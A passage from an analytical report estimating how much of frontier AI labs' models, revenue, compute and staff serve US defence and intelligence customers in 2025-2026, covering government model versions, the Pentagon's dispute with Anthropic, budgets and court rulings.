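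Counting products instead of models would give a higher number. Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* lists four products through which an agency can get its models: Claude on Amazon's cloud, Claude on Google's cloud, Claude Gov on Amazon's cloud, and Claude for Government. These contain only two model families, Claude and Claude Gov.

Special conditions on a model's use don't make it a new version either. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026) notes that Anthropic sets extra data-retention and access rules for Fable 5.1. These rules apply wherever Anthropic offers the model, so a bank and an Army unit get the same version.

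The register should classify each release as a public model on a secure server, a public model with altered refusals, or a separately trained model. Only the last two count as separate versions. Outsiders can't inspect the weights, so the classification depends on what the developer or customer has disclosed, and it should often be "unclear".

### The register for 2025 and 2026

| Developer and release | Available from | Who may use it | Network | Type |
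|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Gov | June 2025 | National-security agencies | Classified, up to Top Secret | Altered refusals, perhaps more |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Gov | By mid-2025 | Government agencies | Unclassified | Probably the public model |
| xAI, Grok 4 for government | July 2025 | Government customers | Unclassified | Public model |
| Google, Gemini for Government | 9 December 2025 | Pentagon staff | GenAI.mil, level 5 | Probably the public model, with added tools |
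| Anthropic, Claude for Government | By April 2026 | Federal agencies | FedRAMP High | Public models |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | Government and regulated companies | Amazon's GovCloud | Public model |
| OpenAI and xAI, models in Maven | By September 2026 | Military users | Classified | Unclear |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Mil | 31 August 2026 | Pentagon staff | GenAI.mil, level 5 | Unclear |
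| xAI, Grok for Government | 31 August 2026 | Pentagon staff | GenAI.mil, level 5 | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Government and regulated companies | Amazon's GovCloud | Public model |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | 30 November 2026 | Verified public-sector security teams | Amazon's GovCloud | Restricted model |

Claude Gov is the clearest case of a government version. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes a "custom set" of models that only people working in classified environments may use. It says they "refuse less when engaging with classified information", which is enough to make them a separate version. It also claims that they are better at certain languages and at defence documents, which suggests some extra training, but the company didn't describe any. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models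 with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product who said the models could run in Top Secret settings.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to provide custom models for national-security customers. "Custom" could mean anything from a lightly adjusted public Claude model to one trained separately. No release in the register is confirmed to have been trained separately.

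ChatGPT Mil is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promised a "custom version", and a defence official told Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that it was "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model". But the official was explaining why controlled information can't go on a commercial service. A former official described work such as finding computers, tracking users' permissions and looking for ways to break in, and much of it concerns the environment around the model. The Department of War promised users "a familiar commercial experience" and named no underlying model. My best reading is that ChatGPT Mil is a public model on a secure server, though nothing published rules out changes to what it refuses.

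The Department of War's release on Grok for Government also doesn't identify the model, though it lists three reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks." xAI (2025) had offered government customers Grok 4, its public model, and promised custom models for national security, but there is no public evidence that it has delivered one. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), Gemini for Government came with document retrieval and Google Search, neither of which changes the model's weights.

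Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, comparing users' reactions to ChatGPT and Grok, which had replaced Claude on Maven. The article refers to "military-tuned" models, but neither the companies nor the Pentagon has published what the tuning involves. So the register has one confirmed government version and up to five possible ones: the GenAI.mil versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and the Maven versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

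### A contract that asked for fewer refusals

A customer can define a new version in a contract before anyone builds it. In the documents The Intercept obtained, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". If OpenAI took a public model and changed only how often it refuses, the result would be a separate version under the rule above.

The clause appears in update P00003 to OpenAI's 2025 agreement. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an update with that number. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had rejected the wording and the department had agreed to remove it. Both accounts could be accurate if successive drafts carried the same number, because the signatures might then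 apply to a later version.

OpenAI concedes in its denial that the department proposed the wording, so the request belongs in the register with the status "requested". The papers don't establish that OpenAI agreed to it, built such a model or delivered one. Heavy redactions hide much of the context, and "minimal" has no obvious numerical meaning. It might describe a model that refuses 1% of requests or one that refuses only plainly illegal ones.

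OpenAI's public account of its classified deal does not settle the question either. OpenAI promises not to supply "guardrails off" models and says it runs its own safety systems around the models it does supply. A safety-trained model could still refuse less often than the public one, as Claude Gov does with classified material. The best evidence would be the signed contract or a direct comparison, in which someone with access to both ChatGPT and ChatGPT Mil sent each the same few hundred requests and counted the refusals.

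### Count, capability and use

Anthropic is again the easiest lab to estimate. By this report's hand count, it released at least 16 public models in 2025 and 2026, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 5.5. It also released three restricted models, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, which are unusually good at finding flaws in software. Counting Claude Gov as one version brings the total to at least 20.

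The strict count includes only Claude Gov, because Anthropic built it for defence and intelligence bodies. The broad count adds the Mythos models, which at least one intelligence agency reportedly used. Weighting by capability requires a test score for every version, but Anthropic published none for Claude Gov, so the table uses invented scores: 50 for Claude Gov (which dates from mid-2025), an average of 70 for the public models, and 100 for each Mythos model.

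| Method | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 1 of 20, or 5% | 4 of 20, or 20% |
| Weighted by capability (invented scores) | 3.4% | 24% |
| Weighted by use (revenue as a stand-in) | Probably under 1% | Probably under 1% |

Weighting by capability lowers the strict share because Claude Gov is old, and raises the broad share because the Mythos models are the strongest. Weighting by use lowers both shares, since Claude Gov has far fewer users than a public Claude model. The last row relies on the earlier estimate that national-security customers provided less than 1% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue. That row would be too low if agencies used Claude heavily at a discount.

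The simple count is also sensitive to how versions are counted. Anthropic called Claude Gov a set of models without saying how many it contained. If there were three, the strict share would be 3 of 22, or 14%. For OpenAI, N could be from zero to two, depending on whether ChatGPT Mil and the model in Maven are separate versions. Assuming OpenAI had 20 other versions, its share would be between zero and 9%.

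Counting versions can also understate a model's importance. Anthropic was one of four labs with Pentagon agreements in early 2026, but Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems, as the company noted in its complaint.

### Models released only to selected users

Anthropic restricted the Mythos models because the skills that help defenders find flaws also help attackers. According to Techlusive's *Anthropic shuts down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days after launch* (2026), about 50 vetted organisations had access through the Project Glasswing programme, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against dangerous requests in areas such as cyber-security and biology.

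OpenAI did something similar with its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full features. In both cases the public version refuses more requests, so the limited-access model is a separate version even if the two share most of their training.

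Restricted access counts as a national-security channel only if a defence or intelligence body uses the model for its own work, whatever the reason for the restriction. Apple searching its own software for flaws is commercial security, however dangerous the model. The NSA's reported use of Mythos qualifies, but only for the broad count, because the evidence comes from press reports. A government institute that only tests a model for safety before release is providing oversight, so its access is excluded from N.

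The testers' names aren't public, so we don't know whether the version of Astra with full features went through a national-security channel. The number of versions that did is therefore between zero and one.

Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) is a mixed case because a military command and a civilian benefits office could both qualify for the offer it describes. On 30 November 2026 the company offered Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to verified public-sector security teams on Amazon's government cloud. The offer belongs in the broad count, but an estimator who weights by use would need to know which agencies signed up. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are also on general sale, so their inclusion in this offer doesn't by itself make them government versions.

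The government can also restrict a model without becoming its customer. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national-security authorities, and Anthropic disabled both models. The order removed users, so it does not increase N.

### Months in which the public had the weaker model

A version count doesn't account for timing. The Mythos models are three of the 20 entries, but for part of 2026 an intelligence agency could reportedly use the strongest known model while the public couldn't buy it. A second measure is therefore the number of months in which the strongest existing model was available to a defence or intelligence body but not to the public.

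| Period in 2026 | What the public could use | Did a defence body have something stronger? |
|---|---|---|
| Start of May to about 9 June | Models weaker than Mythos Preview | Yes, if the reports about the NSA are right |
| 12 June to 1 July | Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 | Unknown, because Anthropic had disabled both |
| July to November | Fable 5 and later models | Only in cyber-security, and only if the NSA kept its access |

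The first period lasts about 1.3 months, or 12% of the eleven months from January to November. It would be about a month longer if the NSA had Mythos from the start of April, before Breaking Defense reported its use. The second period ended when the White House cleared the models after a cyber review (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*). *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the original order as a limit on foreign access. American agencies might have kept the models if Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreigners.

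Whether the third period counts depends on the meaning of "strongest". For general work, Fable 5 gave the public much the same ability as Mythos 5, so those months don't count. They do count for cyber-security, where the public version was weaker by design. Including all three periods brings the total to seven months, or 64%. That is an upper bound, partly because the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which was removing Anthropic's models at the time. The measure also covers only publicly known models, and a lab may have a stronger one internally that no customer can use.

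### How to read a deployment announcement

The most common mistake is to record an agreement as a deployment. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini. Only Gemini was deployed on GenAI.mil that year, so entering all four in the 2025 register would have been wrong.

| Model for GenAI.mil | First promise | Target | Live |
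|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | | | 9 December 2025 |
| Grok | December 2025 | Early 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 | Early July 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| Claude | December 2025 | "Soon" | Never added |

Even a date from a senior official can be wrong. In January 2026 Hegseth said that Grok would "go live later this month", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Grok went live more than seven months later. In the earlier agreement, announced in the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, early 2026 was only a target.

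Secondhand reports can mix up separate programmes. In July, Edwards (2026) wrote in *Cameron Stanley* that GenAI.mil already hosted products from OpenAI and SpaceX at the classified levels. Neither company's model was on the platform until the end of August, and then only at level 5. Edwards probably confused GenAI.mil with the May agreements for classified networks. A search for xAI could also miss the August release, which calls the supplier of Grok "Starshield AI".

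Security approval is another stage that comes before use. AWS (2026) announced in June that models on its government cloud had authorisation for levels 4 and 5, which allows Pentagon offices to use them but doesn't show that any do. In September, Anthropic's new public-sector head, Teresa Carlson, said that Mythos and Opus would be available "on the high side", meaning on classified systems (FedScoop, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*). The register should list them as promised until someone confirms that they are running there.

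A model's availability doesn't show how much people use it either. Only about 57% of Pentagon personnel had ever used GenAI.mil when ChatGPT and Grok became available to all of them. Some of those users had little choice, because the Navy had ordered its organisations, including the Marine Corps, to move to the platform by 30 April, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026).

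Access can be narrower than an announcement implies. Anthropic's default seats for federal agencies include its Sonnet and Haiku models but not the stronger Opus. An agency could therefore have access to Opus while most of its staff couldn't select it.

Some national-security use may also happen outside government versions. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil couldn't connect to other software or work inside an inbox, and that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. If any of that was Pentagon work, it ran on the public model, and a register of government versions wouldn't include it.

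## Combining the four measures into a present estimate

The four measures can't all describe the same company. Anthropic has published enough to estimate its revenue, staff and model versions, but the only usage figures for computing power are for GenAI.mil, which runs models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The ranges below are calculated from the evidence in the fifth column, and no company or agency has published any of them.

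| Measure | Company and period | Strict count | Broad count | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Anthropic, 2026 | 0.004% to 0.2% | 0.03% to 1% | Contract obligations and ceilings, company statements to investors and a court | Medium (strict), low (broad) |
| Computing power for inference | Google, OpenAI and xAI together, September 2026 | 0.0002% to 0.05% | 0.0004% to 0.7% | Officials' user counts, assumptions about requests and chips | Low (strict), very low (broad) |
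| Staff | Anthropic, spring to September 2026 | 0.2% to 0.7% | 0.5% to 2% | Titles of job advertisements | Low (both) |
| Model versions | Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | 5% to 14% | 10% to 27% | Release announcements, press reports about the NSA | Medium (strict), low (broad) |

"Medium" means that an official record or company document supports the range and a second source is consistent with it. "Low" means that the range depends on an assumption or a very small sample. "Very low" means that at least one input is a guess with no public evidence.

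The revenue row uses the earlier estimate of about $50 billion for Anthropic's 2026 revenue, which is consistent with the third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes from Bloomberg. The strict range runs from the $2 million on record to a full year at the ceiling rate. The broad range runs from two months at that rate to the $500 million business Anthropic may have planned. In the last row, the 10% counts only Claude Gov and Mythos 5.2, in case the reports about the NSA are wrong, and the 27% counts Claude Gov as three models.

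Averaging the rows would be a mistake because each measure suits a different purpose. The average of the four strict upper ends is about 3.7%, nearly all of it from the version count, and it has no practical use. An investor can use the revenue share to see how much income Anthropic would lose if its defence customers left. A civilian customer worried about losing service in a crisis needs the computing power measure. Staff shares show how much of the company's expertise goes into this work instead of other projects. A regulator who wants to know how many separate products may fall outside civilian rules needs the version count, even if hardly anyone uses those products.

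### Carrying uncertainty through a chain of guesses

The computing row comes from multiplying several uncertain numbers. Multiplying all the low values together and then all the high ones gives a range too wide to be useful, because it assumes that every guess is wrong in the same direction. If each of five factors independently has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding its high value, the chance that all five do is one in 100,000.

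A better method works with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. On a base-10 scale a tenfold difference has a length of 1 and a fivefold difference a length of 0.70. The steps are:

1. Give each factor a low, middle and high value, with roughly a one-in-ten chance that the truth lies beyond each end.
2. Multiply the middle values to get the central estimate.
3. Measure the distance from middle to high for each factor on the logarithmic scale. Square the distances, add them and take the square root.
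4. Raise 10 to that power and multiply the central estimate by the result to get the high end.
5. Do the same with the distances from middle to low, and divide.

The strict count for computing power covers GenAI.mil in September 2026. "Low" in the table means the value that makes the share smaller, which is the larger number for the last two factors.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Distance down | Distance up |
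|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1 million | 1.5 million | 2 million | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Requests per user per week | 3 | 10 | 30 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Tokens per request | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Tokens served per chip-hour | 20 million | 5 million | 1 million | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The three labs' chips for inference (H100-equivalents) | 7 million | 4 million | 2 million | 0.24 | 0.30 |

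The 2 million chips are about half of what the three labs had at the end of 2025, and the other two values allow for growth since then. In the middle case, 15 million requests a week use 75 billion tokens, which take 15,000 chip-hours. A week has 168 hours, so that is about 89 chips running continuously, or 0.0022% of 4 million.

The combined distances are 1.10 downwards and 1.35 upwards. Raising 10 to those powers gives factors of about 12.6 and 22, so the range is 0.0002% to 0.05%. Multiplying the extremes instead would have given 0.00001% to 0.9%, with the top about 70,000 times the bottom.

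The method assumes the factors are independent, but these may not be. People who build agents probably send more requests and longer ones. If those two factors rise together, their distances should be added before squaring, which doubles the high end to about 0.1%. Long requests might also be cheaper to serve per token, which would lower the high end.

For the broad count, the chain needs a sixth factor covering classified networks, intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and allies. Total use might be 1, 3 or 100 times the use of GenAI.mil, where the 100 allows for software that reads intercepted text automatically. No public evidence supports these numbers. With this factor, the range becomes 0.0004% to 0.7%. The sixth factor accounts for more than half of the squared distance from the central estimate to the top of the range, so one token count from a classified network would improve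 the estimate more than any amount of work on the other five factors.

### Checking against the budgets

A top-down check starts from planned government spending and estimates how much of it could reach the labs. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", according to the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The fractions in the third column are guesses.

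| Budget line | Request | Part that could reach frontier labs | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and defences against them | $49.1 billion | 0 to 0.1% | 0 to $49 million |
| Software that lets drones work together | $4.5 billion | 0 to 2% | 0 to $90 million |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | 0 to 2% | 0 to $920 million |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | $2.4 billion | 1% to 20% | $24 million to $480 million |
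| AI "pace-setting projects" | $0.5 billion | 5% to 40% | $25 million to $200 million |
| Total | $102.5 billion | 0.05% to 1.7% | $49 million to $1.7 billion |

The pace-setting projects get the highest fraction because they pay for work that language models already do, such as intelligence reporting and automating the department's own processes. Even so, if one lab of Anthropic's size received all $1.7 billion, the money would be about 3.5% of its 2026 revenue.

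Hardly any of this money can have arrived by late 2026. In mid-October the government was running on stopgap funding, and Congress had passed neither the regular 2027 spending bills nor the separate package on which the request depends, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). A request can also be far larger than a budget, as with the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the group's fiscal 2026 budget at $225.9 million and its 2027 request at $54.6 billion. The Senate's bill offered it an extra $3 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Two per cent of the group's fiscal 2026 budget is $4.5 million.

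The intelligence budget is a better guide to the present, because agencies are already spending it. The government requested $115.5 billion for fiscal 2026, with $81.9 billion for the national programme and $33.6 billion for military intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Congress had appropriated $73.3 billion for the national programme in fiscal 2025, according to *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's 2027 request is again $81.9 billion. The office releases almost nothing beyond the total, so outsiders cannot see how much goes to AI.

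If between 0.05% and 0.5% of the $115.5 billion reached frontier labs, they would receive $58 million to $578 million a year. The 0.5% is a guess based on one figure. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, reports that the whole defence technology sector receives less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract dollars. Companies that build mainly for civilians are unlikely to receive a much larger share of the intelligence agencies' spending.

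Office use by 2 million people would add $360 million a year at OpenAI's normal price of $15 per user per month, which it now waives for governments. The top-down range for late 2026 is therefore about $60 million to $940 million a year across all labs. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* shows that one spending bill funds both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so adding the two sources may count some money twice, but any double counting would only raise the upper bound.

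The contracts give a range that overlaps the top-down one. Known obligations to the four labs total about $15 million, and spending at the ceiling rate would be about $407 million a year. The recorded sum is only a quarter of the low top-down figure, as one would expect if the records omit secret awards and sales through resellers. The overlap isn't strong confirmation, since the top-down range depends on guessed fractions. The high end of that range is more informative, because even the full $940 million, which the labs would have to share, would be less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue.

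### Where the rest of the money goes

Most of what the Pentagon calls AI spending buys things that frontier labs don't make. The drone request includes $16.9 billion for drones and related purchases, $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones, and $13.5 billion for a supply network with leased sites and thousands of container platforms. The $46 billion for AI infrastructure would mostly pay for chips, buildings and electrical equipment. A lab would earn money from that infrastructure only if the Pentagon paid to run the lab's model on it, and the Pentagon could instead choose a model that anyone can download for free.

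Lackey explains that military commands usually buy AI software from their operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs, and that the war with Iran had drained those accounts by the summer of 2026. The White House's request for $87.6 billion in emergency funds had no dedicated line for AI software. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells planning software to these commands and would gain from such a line, as he acknowledges. His account of which budget pays for what is easy to check, though, and it helps explain why the Pentagon spends little on models despite its ambitious orders about AI. When a command does buy a tool, the lab that supplies the model gets only part of the payment, as with Maven.

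### How large a hidden contract would have to be

The budget totals also help address the worry that a secret contract has made all these estimates wrong. Suppose we conclude that national-security work brings in less than 5% of a lab's revenue. The table shows how much a hidden contract would have to bring in per year to overturn that conclusion by itself.

| Lab | Revenue used | Hidden contract needed | As a share of the $115.5 billion intelligence request |
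|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $50 billion, 2026 estimate | $2.5 billion | 2.2% |
| Google | Google Cloud's $43 billion, 2024 | $2.2 billion | 1.9% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion run rate, June 2025 | $500 million | 0.4% |
| xAI | $2 billion, assumed | $100 million | 0.09% |

Anthropic would need a contract slightly larger than the Pentagon's whole request for classified "AI-enabled deterrence", and that contract would have to last through a year in which the president told agencies to stop using Claude, which is hard to believe. The contract figure for OpenAI is too low because its revenue has grown since June 2025, and each extra $10 billion of revenue adds $500 million to the contract needed. The conclusion is weakest for xAI, because a $100 million contract would be easy to hide and the Pentagon could reach that sum by spending its 2025 agreement at the ceiling rate.

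Company accounts would expose some of these contracts but not others. A company has to include secret sales in its revenue even if it can't describe them. Anthropic's statement to investors that government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue should therefore cover classified contracts too, and it all but rules out a direct one of $2.5 billion. (It also means that the government was neither of the two unnamed customers that, according to ITPro, each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.)

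Sales through other companies are harder to rule out. A contractor that resold $2.5 billion of Claude to an intelligence agency would be about as large a customer as the average of Anthropic's five biggest, but Anthropic would not have to name it. Cloud sales could hide the most, at about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, based on figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Smaller orders would not stand out among the more than 1,900 customers that each spent at least $1 million in a year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Auditors check that the revenue is genuine and have no reason to ask who used the models.

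Cloud fees would not disguise a hidden sale either, because Anthropic records them as an expense and its revenue includes the full price that the agency paid. Reuters calculated that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025 (*Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, Business Standard, 2026).

The other labs' accounts would reveal less. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts. Alphabet does, but $2.2 billion is about 0.6% of its 2024 revenue, far below the 10% at which it would have to disclose a customer's share. A secret Grok contract would be hidden among SpaceX's existing government sales.

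### Small shares and large influence

Even if these shares are accurate, critics can object that they don't measure a government's access to a lab's models or its influence over the lab. A government that provides 0.5% of a lab's revenue may still get the newest models before anyone else, exceptions from the rules that bind other customers, and a say in how the lab designs its products. For example, the NSA reportedly used Mythos while the public couldn't buy it.

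The dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence for the second. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon agreement to forbid mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, dropped Anthropic and signed agreements with competitors that allow "lawful operational use". The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms* (2026) concludes that any AI company that sets such limits will be replaced by one that doesn't. The disputed agreement was tiny compared with what these companies earn elsewhere.

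There is also some evidence that national-security customers have a say in model design. When Anthropic released Claude Gov, Ramasamy said the models drew on feedback from these customers (FedScoop, *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers*). Kate Jensen, then Anthropic's head of sales, said its technical teams were solving problems "directly alongside the warfighter" (FedScoop, *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC*). Anthropic also set up an 11-member advisory council, including a former senator and intelligence chief, to guide the use of its models in defence and government (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*).

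The objection is right that influence is what matters, but influence is a different quantity from share. Share measures how much of a lab's activity serves national-security customers, while influence is how differently the lab would behave without them. The two can move in opposite directions. In 2026 Anthropic's defence sales were shrinking, yet it switched off two models because of the June export order. Its prospectus lists that order among government actions that could hurt the business, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business ahead of IPO*. In issuing the order, the government acted as a regulator and bought nothing. Conversely, the Pentagon could raise the share by giving every clerk a chatbot, without changing anything about the model.

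Revenue doesn't explain the labs' choices very well either. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because the Pentagon paid it so little. The Next Web put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $30 billion soon after the break. But as far as anyone can tell, the labs that accepted the terms weren't earning much from the Pentagon. Their reasons probably included future contracts, patriotism or the wish to stay on good terms with the administration, which a revenue share doesn't measure.

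Measuring influence would take different records. For access, an estimator could extend the earlier count of months in which a defence body had a stronger model than the public. For exceptions, someone could compare the government's usage terms with the public ones clause by clause and add the refusal test suggested for ChatGPT Mil. Design is harder to measure because it would need a log of every change that a defence or intelligence body requested, whether the lab agreed, and whether the change also reached the public model, and nobody has published such a log. One entry would be the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI says it rejected. The contract papers that The Intercept is obtaining through its lawsuit are the most likely place to find more.

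## How fast government use of frontier models has changed

The late-2026 estimates will go out of date, and past changes are the best guide to how quickly. Four recent changes and two older ones have known dates, and most also have a known size.

| Change | Start | End | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's move away from Claude | 27 February 2026 | 5 October 2026 | From the only frontier model on classified networks to, officially, no use |
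| Reported GenAI.mil users | 9 December 2025 | 1 May 2026 | 0 to 1.3 million |
| Use of models in the Iran war | 28 February 2026 | Still under way in late September | No published figure |
| Withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | The same day | Every user |
| Defence share of US output | 1940 | 1944 | 1.7% to about 37% |
| Military share of integrated-circuit sales | 1962 | 1968 | 100% to 37% |

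### Replacing Claude

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and allowed a six-month phase-out, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The same day, Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of defence contracts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) dates his formal determination to 3 March. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

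The Pentagon signed a classified deal with OpenAI on the day of the break. Nine weeks later, on 1 May, it announced a wider list of replacements. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the announcement named seven companies that morning and that Oracle joined them later that day.

On 15 June, 108 days after the break, the Pentagon wrote on X that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). On 10 September, after 195 days, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported. On 5 October, 220 days after the break and 39 days past the six-month deadline, the Pentagon said it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

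The June percentage is for "AI workflows" and the September one is for classified systems, and the Pentagon has not disclosed the total that either percentage is based on. If the two measured the same thing, the remaining Claude work would have halved about every two months, with a third left after 108 days (a halving every 68 days) and a tenth left after 195 days (a halving every 59 days).

The reported share also depends on whether it counts workflows or requests. Suppose the department had 100 workflows that used Claude and moved 90 of them, but the remaining ten handled half of all requests. It could truthfully report that 90% of workflows had moved, even though only half of the requests had.

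The Pentagon is also an interested party because it was fighting Anthropic in court and wanted to show that it could do without the company. The two-thirds figure came out on the Monday after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's newest models, and the 90% figure came out two weeks before an appeals court ruled on the designation. No one has independently checked either figure.

Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC story republished by the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline, cites people familiar with the matter who said Claude was still part of Maven and supporting operations against Iran about a week before the October statement. The sources included former officials and contractors, some of whom may have preferred Claude. Both accounts could be partly right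 if Palantir switched the main Maven functions early and left Claude running in some smaller ones.

The Pentagon may have kept using Claude after October. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, and he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a partisan site, so it deserves less weight than the department's own statement. Taken literally, Michael's answer does not rule out other uses, such as finding flaws in the department's own software. I would treat 220 days as the time it took to remove Claude from most military work, not as proof that all use ended.

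Revenue and use changed at very different speeds. The Pentagon cancelled its contract with Anthropic around the end of February, but its staff kept using Claude for seven months. An estimator who looked only at payments would have dated the end of the relationship to the spring.

The move also provides little information about the labs as a group. If an analyst sends the same question to ChatGPT instead of Claude, Anthropic's N falls and OpenAI's rises, but their combined N stays the same. So the 220 days measure how quickly the Pentagon can change suppliers, not how quickly it can increase its use of AI.

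### The court cases in December 2026

Anthropic has won one case and lost the other, and the loss is the one that currently matters for Pentagon purchases. The Pentagon had designated the company under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate suit on 9 March. On 27 August, the last day of the six-month phase-out, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in California struck down the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements.

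The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and challenges to it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation, two to one.

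The judges' reasoning could apply to any lab that trains and updates its own models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that they did not require any sign of malice. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send out updates that changed it, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority also found that the designation was a response to the failed contract talks and not to Anthropic's speech. That finding conflicts with the California ruling.

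On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to hear the case again. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). News coverage up to 3 December reported no decision.

Requests for rehearing usually fail. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the dissent and the conflict with California make a rehearing more likely than usual.

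The Pentagon can keep excluding Claude until the court acts, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* notes. Some federal contractors may also have to report where they use Anthropic's products in government work and remove them if the Pentagon tells them to. A final victory for Anthropic would lift the ban but wouldn't oblige the Pentagon to buy anything. The department has spent seven months moving its work to other models, so Anthropic's share of defence use would probably recover more slowly than it fell.

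### GenAI.mil's first ten months

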